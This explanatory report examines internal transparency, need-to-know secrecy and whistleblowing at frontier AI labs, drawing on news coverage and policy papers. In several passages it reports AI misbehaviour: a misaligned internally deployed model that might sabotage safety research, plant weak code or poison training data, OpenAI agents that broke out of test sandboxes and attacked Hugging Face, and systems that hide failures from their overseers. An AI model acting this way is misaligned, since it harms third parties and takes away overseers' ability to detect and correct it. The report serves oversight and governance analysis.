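# Internal transparency and whistleblowing at frontier AI labs

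## Why employees' knowledge matters, and what they need in order to use it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies decide largely in private how to train and test their models, when to release them and how to divide computing power among their teams. Internal transparency is the extent to which a company's staff can see the facts and reasons behind such decisions. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, learned through one's work, to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it. Whistleblowing depends on internal transparency because employees cannot report a danger they have no way of seeing.

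### What a lab knows and outsiders do not

Developers usually know about a model for some time before the public sees it. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten, according to Buck's post for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He thinks this lead has since shrunk because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. His median guess is that private access to one company would now teach him about as much as seeing all the semi-public information, including rumours, from 2.5 months in the future. This is one well-connected researcher's estimate, but he reports that the company staff he asked hold a similar median view. He expects the lead to grow again if one company gets far enough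 ahead to stop hurrying its releases. He thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about how companies train models to behave, what goes wrong in that training and how staff deal with it, followed by early news of capabilities.

A model can also do consequential work without being released. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company, often before the public gets it, and some of that use goes into building the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could use this position to skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successors' training data. Public pressure does little to correct problems with internal deployment. When a released product goes wrong, customers and journalists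 notice and the company often fixes it, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that nobody outside can complain about a system that only employees use. In spring 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* described internal deployment as having no governance at all. California now requires regular, confidential summaries of the risks to be sent to a state office.

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what an outsider would need to know to judge such a deployment. It includes how far the internal models surpass the public ones, what share of internal computing goes to them, how long they work without a human steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It also includes whether the company has tried to fool its own monitoring, and how. Companies volunteer some of this information, but they have less reason to volunteer a failed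 test, and the researchers expect developers to hold back results that point to weak safeguards.

A company's compute budget is equally hard to see from outside. Compute is the computing power a company uses to train, test and run its models. The supply is finite, so computing time used for a product is unavailable for safety experiments. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that ten current and former employees described a shift of resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected that description and said long-term research accounts for the majority of OpenAI's compute. Newspaper readers cannot check either account, but an employee with access to the allocation figures might be able to.

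Companies have reasons not to publish everything. Rivals could infer from a compute figure that a new training run is under way, long before release, and seeing a company shift towards internal use could lead them to speed up their own shift. Details of a monitoring system help anyone who wants to evade it. Charnock and colleagues take these risks seriously and propose public summaries, backed by fuller reports to regulators and trusted third parties. They concede, however, that a report is hard to verify without access to the models and the systems around them. Employees already have some of that access, so they can compare what the company tells a regulator with what happened, without revealing secrets to anyone outside the company.

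In at least one case, employees' judgement has already served as the main evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests, so it based its conclusion about their capability, and therefore about risk, primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. The survey's value depends on who those 16 people were and how freely they answered, which their colleagues are better placed than outsiders to know.

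Employees' knowledge is still limited. Labs divide information among teams, and employees learn about competitors by rumour, as outsiders do. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an informed outsider and the chief executive, so the chief executive would still know a good deal more than the employee. Insiders also misjudge things, as when the reception of ChatGPT surprised the people who had built it.

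### Who decides inside a lab

OpenAI has published enough about its procedures to serve as an example, though other labs have their own committees and titles. Its central document is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set danger level. The framework sets two such levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

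Applying the framework involves three bodies. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee then oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter as the committee's chair and stated that company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee therefore gets much of its information from the people it oversees, unless other staff can reach it.

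OpenAI began to rewrite its safety framework in August 2026, a month after its own AI agents broke into another company's systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By November, a model had to pass one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the safety advisory group "may" review the company's determinations and that the safety committee may oversee them. An employee cannot tell from that sentence which decisions must go to either body.

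Executives also control the computing power that research needs. The Irish Times reported that researchers at OpenAI apply to executives for computing credits. A refusal can therefore end a safety project without any committee considering safety.

In these arrangements, the main role of ordinary staff is to notice problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet Californian and European rules, lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may detect a safety incident, along with automated monitoring and user complaints (OpenAI, 2026). Only the advisory group, executive leadership and five office-holders, such as the general counsel, can propose changes to the framework, so an engineer who thinks a rule is wrong has to persuade one of them.

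Some labs also let outside evaluators, which are independent organisations, examine their models, records or practices. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. Each company could redact information about itself and, until it approved the use of its information, could withdraw without public notice.

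### Challenge, whistleblowing and leaks

An internal challenge is an employee's attempt to question or change a decision through the company's own people and procedures. It differs from an ordinary research disagreement, such as one between two colleagues over whether a test measures deception or confusion. They can settle that with another experiment, and neither accuses anyone of breaking a rule or hiding a danger. The disagreement becomes a challenge when one of them asks a person in charge to hold back a model because of it.

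Some internal challenges are also whistleblowing, since reporting a suspected danger to the company's own compliance office counts. But the law does not protect every whistleblower. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), protection usually depends on both the subject of the report and the channel used. Someone who reports a real danger to the wrong recipient may therefore be unprotected.

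Leaking a trade secret means passing on confidential commercial information without permission. People may do this without any concern about danger. Buck, for example, mentions researchers who spontaneously tell him what seem to be important proprietary secrets. But one document can contain both a secret design and evidence of a hazard, so an employer may treat its disclosure as a leak when the employee meant it as a warning. The disagreement over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 is roughly of this kind. OpenAI says it dismissed them for how they handled sensitive information, not for their safety concerns. The researchers dispute this in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

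Public disclosure by the company is different again, because managers choose the contents and the date, as when a lab publishes test results alongside a new model. Bommasani and colleagues note that most of what the public knows about developers' practices comes from such deliberate disclosure.

Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm that an employer imposes because someone raised a concern. The motive is hard to prove, since employers dismiss people for many reasons and a manager who wants to punish a critic can usually cite a different one.

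### Five conditions and a skipped test

For their knowledge to change a decision, employees need five things: access to the facts, enough context to interpret them, someone to tell, an answer from a person with authority, and safety from punishment. This list is a way to analyze the process and does not come from a statute or a company's policy.

In a hypothetical case, a lab's safety framework requires it to test every new model's hacking ability before all employees may use the model. On Monday the lab opens a new model to all employees. On Wednesday an engineer repairing the test database finds hacking test results for an earlier version of the model but none for the version now in use.

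She found the gap because her repair job gave her access to the database. If the lab had restricted the database to the testing team, she would have seen a model that worked well, and she would have had no reason to ask questions.

A missing entry proves little by itself, though. The testers may have stored the result elsewhere, or decided that the earlier version was similar enough for its result to still apply. Real rules contain such exceptions. For example, OpenAI checks every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. So the engineer needs the text of the rule and the record of any exception. Without them, she will probably either assume that somebody had a good reason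 or raise a false alarm that makes colleagues less willing to listen next time.

If she gets both and finds no exception, she has to tell someone, and her manager, who ran the launch, is a poor choice. NDTV Profit's *Blocked At Work?* describes an email address through which OpenAI staff can bring everyday obstacles to senior leadership. Former employees say it led to a pilot scheme for parking spaces and work on a better system for granting credits to use the company's models, but a former team leader who had received dozens of these complaints found them highly disruptive. It is unclear whether a missed safety test belongs in the same inbox. An outside evaluator might listen, but its contract determines what it can do with her account. According to the terms quoted by TheZvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of four organisations that signed agreements with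 OpenAI in November 2026, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If the engineer knows of nobody suitable to tell, she remains the only person who has noticed the gap.

She writes to a colleague on the safety team, who agrees with her and thanks her. But the colleague can neither order the test nor withdraw the model, so the model stays in use. Her message has to reach someone who can do one or the other, and that person has to reply. The process can work even if the reply is no, for example if an executive shows her an equivalent test that she had missed. Silence or a late reply is worse. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic allowed 24 hours for testing the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before opening it to wide internal use. At that pace, a reply after two weeks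 would come long after the model had entered use.

Safety from punishment comes last on the list, but it affects the engineer before she has written to anyone. If the last person to report such a gap lost a promotion, she may well finish her repair and say nothing. A colleague with savings and another job offer might still speak up, so without protection, who reports depends on who can bear the risk rather than on what they know. The law may not reassure her either, because many protections cover only reports of illegal conduct. Bommasani and colleagues describe almost exactly her case, in which a company releases a model without taking the steps its own safety policy prescribes, as one that may break no existing law. California has since passed a law, but its main protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and an engineer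 who repairs databases may not be one of them.

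## How labs restrict what their own staff can see

The engineer in the example above found the missing test because she could open the database. A lab can prevent such a discovery by locking the test results, but if she knows the new model exists, she can still ask whether the testers have finished, even though the answer is harder to confirm. If the lab keeps the model itself secret, nobody outside the project knows there is anything to ask about.

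At OpenAI and Anthropic, many staff evidently know that powerful unreleased models exist. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their newest models, and that some want to stop training new models altogether. This debate could hardly have spread if only the people building the models knew about them. But Hindustan Times describes the internal designs of OpenAI's models as among the company's most closely guarded secrets, so an employee may know that a new model writes down less of its reasoning without knowing which design change caused that.

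### Chat channels and code names

OpenAI and Anthropic communicate largely on Slack, a workplace messaging program. In calv.info's *Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer who worked there from May 2024 until the summer of 2025 recalls about ten emails in his entire time at the company. An Anthropic employee told Salesforce, which owns Slack and so has an interest in the answer, that Slack was the company's "source of truth" as it grew to 1,600 people. The channels an employee can open therefore largely determine what she knows about other teams.

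A private channel is a chat group that only invited members can find, read or search. In Slack's usual set-up, any employee can create one without asking a manager or the security team, and the members decide whom to invite. People create private channels for ordinary reasons, such as discussing a job candidate, so the number of channels is a poor measure of how secretive a company is. Private channels cause problems when members use them to settle something that others should have checked. Colleagues who don't know the channel exists cannot ask to join it, and they may conclude that nobody has discussed the problem.

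A company can also divide Slack into separate workspaces. The former OpenAI engineer remembers "a handful" of them with different permissions, and says the company guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely than other information. Administrators control access to each workspace, so ordinary employees can't view other workspaces or invite colleagues into their own.

Many frontier labs began as research groups that prized openness, according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). OpenAI says the hacker reached only channels available to the whole company. If so, any employee at the time could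 have read the same material. Executives told the staff about the break-in at a company meeting that April and also told the board, but not the public.

The episode also shows that an open channel is a security risk, because anyone who gets into an employee's account can read what the employee can. The weakness persisted, and in 2026 independent security researchers said they had found bugs through which they could view OpenAI employees' internal communications, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

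A small channel can still help an employee challenge a decision if the right person is in it. In the summer of 2026, the OpenAI safety researcher Mikita Balesni wanted AI companies to avoid designs that would let models reason at length without writing down the steps. He posted a link to an outside researcher's proposal in a Slack channel of two dozen staff. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was in the channel, so the argument could reach someone with authority directly. It is unclear whether other employees could have joined, but those outside the channel could not add evidence or follow the replies there.

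Code names work differently, because people use them in the open. A project's leaders choose a word, and those involved can then book rooms or discuss deadlines without describing the work. OpenAI called o1 "Strawberry" during development. A colleague who overhears the word learns that a project exists, which a private channel would have hidden. She can ask what it is, though she may get no answer. A code name stops protecting the project once somebody outside connects the two. The former OpenAI engineer regularly saw press stories about things the company had not yet announced to its own staff.

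### Need-to-know project groups

Under need-to-know access, staff may see information only if their own task requires it. The Financial Times described OpenAI's version, known as "information tenting", in July 2025, and Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* relays the main details. While OpenAI was developing o1, only employees with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared office areas. Some staff found it almost impossible to work this way. "You either had everything or nothing," one person familiar with the policies told the newspaper. OpenAI later refined the system but kept dividing information by project. According to The Decoder, employees could by then open only the projects they had clearance for.

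A tent mainly hides the content of a project. Colleagues outside can see that some people have stopped talking about their work, and they may know the code name, so they can guess that something important is going on, but they cannot judge whether it is safe. The all-or-nothing rule would have made this worse for anyone with a narrow question. For example, a safety researcher might need to know only whether the team ran a certain test. If she had to be cleared for everything to find out, including the training methods a rival would most like to have, a cautious project leader would have good reason to refuse. With finer permissions, the leader could show her the test record and keep the methods private.

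It is not public who decided on the clearances for o1. Employees told The New York Times, whose report DT Next republished, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions in 2026. If they also decide who can join a project group, an employee who suspects that the restrictions are hiding a safety problem has to appeal to the executives who imposed them.

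Accounts of the policy differ on its origin. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, places tenting in a security programme that followed the release of a competing model by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models by "distillation", which means training one model on another's output. But OpenAI had already released o1 in 2024, so the tent around it came before DeepSeek's release. The Financial Times' opening lines, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reproduces, instead describe security work that had been under way since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek's release. The number of articles about tenting adds little support to either account, because Maginative, The Decoder, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) and several others all retell the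 same newspaper report, which relied on unnamed people close to the company.

### Code and document permissions

Sixteen months later, Reuters described nearly the opposite situation at OpenAI. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which carries the Reuters text of November 2026, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or "monorepo". Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. In the past, OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. Some employees had complained to top leaders and the board, starting before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, because they feared that foreign governments could get the material fairly easily.

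OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo leaves out some of its code and the critical details of its models, including the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

The two newspaper reports are compatible, because OpenAI could have put a few projects in tents and left the rest of its code open to most engineers. Its reply to Reuters suggests roughly that. Under this arrangement, an engineer could read an ordinary product's code and check, for example, whether its safety filter is switched on. But the restricted projects probably include the company's newest models, where a missed problem could do the most harm, and an engineer outside those projects would have to rely on what their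 members tell her.

How much an employee notices about material she can't open depends on how it is restricted. The engineers who run a repository set its permissions, and they can often hide it from people without access. A document's author usually decides who can open it. A colleague who follows a link to a restricted document typically reaches a page where she can request access, so she at least knows that the document exists and that somebody can open it. Without the link, she may see nothing.

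Document permissions mostly fail through neglect. An author shares a file with the whole company because that is quicker than listing names, then forgets about it. Or the author restricts access and later leaves the company, and nobody remaining knows to give access to the person who needs it. *The Rise of Transparency* (Pike, 2026) describes a related problem in companies generally. Four people in one room know what everybody is doing, but as a company grows, its old documents cause more leaks and legal trouble. Some companies then move towards need-to-know rules, and Pike's examples are Apple and Palantir.

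Giving staff access to code does not ensure that they know what other teams have built. The former OpenAI engineer found that the company had about half a dozen separate shared libraries for jobs such as managing queues, because each team built what it needed and no central group planned the code as a whole. Many of his colleagues could presumably have found one another's versions, but apparently did not look or preferred their own.

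### Separate computers and unrecorded conversations

A lab can also move a project onto machines that only some staff can use. Security and infrastructure teams normally control these machines. The Decoder reports that, to prevent the theft of model weights, OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval to connect to the internet. According to the office of US Representative Lieu, the company announced isolated testing environments and additional monitoring for its more capable models in August 2026.

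If a lab runs tests on a computer cut off from the internet and requires a separate account to use it, employees without that account cannot watch the tests or read the records. Disconnecting the computer does not hide anything from them by itself. OpenAI said it had introduced "universal monitoring for risky actions and misalignment" wherever its model Astra acted as an agent, including in training. Such monitoring helps employees scrutinize the lab's work only if people outside the project can read some of the results.

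In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which researchers stress-test new models, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews. If only the people who adapted an environment have access to it, there may be no one else who can spot a dangerous change.

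Some decisions leave no written record to restrict. A few managers can settle a question in person or on a call, and whoever arranges the meeting decides who attends and whether anyone takes notes. Colleagues later see the outcome, such as a launch date or a refused request for computing time, but not the reasons. Messaging apps such as Signal have a similar effect when participants set their messages to delete automatically. The missing records make it harder to establish later who knew about a risk and when, and an executive who asked for another test may be unable to prove it.

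The best-documented case of disappearing messages at a frontier lab involves employees who wanted more scrutiny. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security officers found that some of the three safety researchers the company later dismissed had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with a researcher outside the company. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called the setting "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, while OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal. The case does not show that executives use disappearing messages to make safety decisions.

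There is also no good evidence for the broader suspicion that labs have moved discussions of safety or compute from open channels to closed ones. The closest is a single anonymous recollection in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former OpenAI employee wrote that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even for people who worked there: "I could never really tell what we had promised". Nor could the former employee tell whether the company had kept those promises or who was working on them. This does not establish that the information had ever been open, or that anybody hid it. No first-hand account of a lab moving discussions of compute this way appears to be public.

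Disorder, as well as deliberate restriction, could keep staff uninformed. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year, and an engineer who described that period writes that communication within the company broke under the strain. Three or four prototypes of Codex, its coding agent, were in circulation before the company settled on one. In an organisation that large and fast-moving, news reaches other teams only if someone makes an effort to pass it on. An employee who cannot find out whether a promised test took place therefore has trouble telling whether a manager has restricted the answer or nobody has written it down.

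There is very little first-hand public evidence about who can see what at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. At least one employee could therefore copy a great deal, but the conviction does not establish how many of his colleagues could have read the same pages.

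### Anthropic's open notebooks

Anthropic's managers say that staff write much of their thinking where colleagues can read it. Amol Avasare, the head of growth, said on a podcast that every employee has a personal Slack "notebook" open to other staff. Employees, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, use it to post what they are thinking about and working on. According to Digital Today, Business Insider reported in April 2026 that Avasare encourages employees to "argue with Dario". Amodei also addresses the company every two weeks. He told Fortune (2026) that he speaks for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics, and answers employees' questions.

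Because notebooks are readable by default in this arrangement, an owner decides what to write but does not have to think of everyone who might need to read it. A researcher who has never met the author can come across a plan and object, and other people can see the objection and any reply. This deals with two of the difficulties the engineer faced in the earlier example, finding someone to tell and getting an answer.

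Avasare and Amodei both have reasons to present their company as candid, and a newcomer who disagreed with Amodei in public might describe it differently. Outside reporting offers some support for their account. Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, writes that Amodei often sends long messages to employees and that they almost never leak. By March 2026, Heath could find only two exceptions, a note about courting investors in the Middle East and another about the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Companies don't usually write such notes for publication, so the leaks suggest that Amodei does share delicate matters with his staff. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, adds that Amodei trusted employees to keep what he told them confidential, and continued to do so as Anthropic grew from a small research group into a very large company.

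Still, employees choose what to put in their notebooks, so staff who read Amodei's reasons for a decision may not see the test results or compute figures behind it. They can dispute his reasoning, but they would need that data to dispute his facts. It is also not public how many of Anthropic's channels are private, or whether its most sensitive projects are kept outside the open system, as OpenAI's are.

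In late October 2026, Cathedral Systems, a cybersecurity start-up, said it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the access as less serious, saying it included some business contact information and basic user account records.

### What AI search does to loose permissions

For years, clutter protected much of the information that labs left open to staff by making it hard to find and use. An employee with permission to read a document still had to know that it existed, guess what it was called and understand it. People familiar with OpenAI's monorepo told Reuters that its density and complexity may have deterred some would-be attackers. An AI search tool removes most of the work of finding and understanding documents. An employee can ask a question in ordinary words, and the tool searches every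 file it can reach and combines fragments from several of them into an answer, which may be sensitive even if no single fragment is.

A criminal case involving an OpenAI engineer illustrates the danger. Abdulrahman Alfozan faces a federal charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool intended for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out which officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. The allegations are unproven, but if they are accurate, he did not have to break into anything to get this information, because the company had given him the tool. Pike has heard of milder cases at other companies, where employees using AI search came across pay data left visible by accident.

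The same tool could help the engineer find a missing safety test through a deliberate search rather than by chance during a repair. She could ask which tests the safety framework requires for the new model, where the results are, and whether anyone had recorded an exception. Employees whose jobs have little to do with safety could make such checks in a few minutes. But they might hesitate if they thought the company recorded their questions, and the detail in the court filing suggests that OpenAI may be able to reconstruct an employee's searches.

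Pike expects most companies to give staff access to more internal documents, because AI tools are more useful to employees who can search more of them. His argument concerns ordinary software firms, where the main harm from secrecy is wasted work. Frontier labs also have to consider rivals and foreign governments. OpenAI has reportedly tightened access, and it lists insider threats among the dangers its security programme addresses.

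When labs tighten access, AI search can mislead their employees in a new way. A well-designed tool searches only the files that the employee's own account can open. If the record of a test is in a repository that an engineer can't open, her search will find no such test, just as it would if nobody had run it.

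## Does secrecy inside a lab make it safer?

Labs defend need-to-know rules mainly as protection against theft. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A lab's model weights and designs are worth stealing.
2. Employees are one route by which a thief can get them.
3. Each additional person with access adds to the risk.
4. Therefore a lab should give access only to people who need it for their work.

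The first premise holds most clearly for weights. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training or keeping the developer's safeguards. The premise is less certain for designs. Buck and Anders, in the Redwood Research essay on inside information, doubt that the companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. They add that this comparison probably overrates the open models, because their developers seem to have trained them partly on the output of closed ones.

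The second premise has a proven example. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced an indictment accusing Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of moving AI trade secrets from Google's network to his personal account while secretly affiliating himself with companies in China. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026.

The third premise follows mostly from arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the material through theft, carelessness or a hacked account, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 3% with 30 people and about 95% with 3,000. A lab can lower each person's chance by vetting and monitoring, but the overall chance of a leak still rises with the number of people with access.

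Secrecy inside a lab makes the lab safer only if the thefts it prevents would do more harm than the mistakes it leaves undiscovered. Whether that is true depends on the material being restricted. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the best-known public guidance, recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them. This advice applies only to the weights, so a lab can follow it fully and still show every employee the model's test results.

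### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025, on 9 October. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to attend them. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

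In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors later described hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. They said dozens of the files captured conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about what "may be trade secrets". They also alleged that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

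No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. Alfozan is charged only with intercepting oral communications and has pleaded not guilty. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors had said a week earlier that they knew of no evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft, but that one of them said at the hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

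If the allegations are accurate, they support the first two premises, since an employee thought the company's private conversations worth recording. They give less support to narrowing access further. OpenAI had already excluded Alfozan from meetings in that room, and he allegedly used the recorder to get around the exclusion. The room had no security camera at the time. A camera, or regular searches for devices, would have dealt with the alleged method without reducing other staff's access to information.

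Two details favour tighter access. The recorder had been in place for only about two days, so it cannot have made the recordings from earlier in September. If Alfozan made some of those in meetings he was entitled to attend, shorter invitation lists might have kept the conversations from him. He also allegedly used the company's AI search tool to look up executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. Hardly any engineers need executives' travel plans to do their jobs or check safety decisions, so OpenAI could restrict access to them with almost no disruption.

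Restricting internal access can also weaken security, because employees find flaws in systems they can see. Months before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, two employees emailed top executives about inadequate security, according to The New York Times. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The warning didn't prevent the escapes, but the employees could give it only because they knew how the tests worked. The staff who complained to OpenAI's leaders about wide access to its code, among them Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2023, also based their complaints on what they had seen inside the company.

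OpenAI seems to accept part of this reasoning for outsiders. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces a 3 November statement in which OpenAI invited Cathedral Systems, the start-up that had said it hacked Anthropic, to test its defences. OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for reporting critical weaknesses.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

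Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds one to keep it secret by default for some months, with only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff knowing what it can do. He thinks the leaders will want to keep it secret for longer because they fear a public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down. Meanwhile, they will use the system to automate their research and build stronger ones.

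His first objection concerns mistakes. Under these conditions, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their worries to act on. In one of his examples, a redesign would probably let researchers read the system's high-level thoughts, but it would take time and money and make the system less powerful, and it might not work. Leaders in a hurry could easily persuade themselves that the system was behaving well enough without it, and hardly anyone would be in a position to disagree. Kokotajlo worries most about failures in which the system tries to stop people from noticing the problem. He thinks one such failure could be catastrophic once a system has wide permissions.

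The arithmetic that supports restricting information also supports sharing it more widely. Suppose each informed reader has a 1% chance of catching a particular mistake and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 26% with 30 readers and about 95% with 300. Increasing the number from 300 to 3,000 adds at most five percentage points, but it raises the yearly risk of a leak from 26% to 95%, on the figures used earlier. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that readers judge independently, which colleagues with the same training and the same manager often don't. Still, the numbers suggest that a lab could gain a lot by informing hundreds of people instead of dozens, without informing everyone.

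Kokotajlo's second objection is about power and applies even if the system does exactly what its makers want. The few people in control could tell it to help them take over the government. They might also misuse it in smaller ways, such as asking it how to avoid a trial over their earlier reckless decisions. He predicts that they would bring in the White House, partly as protection against whistleblowers. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would be inclined to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

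A reader commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* challenges the idea that openness would solve this. The reader argues that whoever chooses the system's goals holds the power, and that humanity has no reliable way to make that choice together. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. He claims only that more people would join the debate beforehand and that a seizure of power would be less likely if the rest of society knew what was going on.

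He writes that he is not confident in his forecast, and the secrecy he predicts has not fully arrived. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic know about powerful unreleased models. Buck and Anders note that Anthropic published test results for Mythos a month after it began using the model internally, when it had no plans to release Mythos. That could change if one company pulls far ahead.

### Whether openness helps competitors

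Kokotajlo wants companies to post their best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. Each company would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its systems do not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it on social media without prior approval. He does not want companies to publish everything, and would keep weights away from terrorists, for example.

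In the comments, one reader objected that these measures would considerably speed up other American companies and the developers of open models. Published results would show them which research works and help them raise very large investments, and access to the models would let them train their own models on the output. The reader thought the disagreement might be about how large this speed-up would be.

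In his essay, Kokotajlo says he used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening whether or not the American public does, and points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate the downsides of openness, since a rival would learn little from a safety case about how to build a stronger model.

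This answer works better for China than for American competitors, who, as the reader remarked, probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. It also accounts only for effort. A company already working as hard as it can could still go faster if it learned which method works. OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make models reason in writing before they answer. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about this. If so, disclosure would have told rivals more than OpenAI realised.

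Another participant replied that the effect on safety depends on whether the leading company would use a longer lead to spend more on safety. They also suspected that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is going on already, while the public can dismiss it as hype because there is no credible source. The reader who had raised the objection was sympathetic, but put the chance that public pressure would on balance reduce safety spending at between 2% and 20%.

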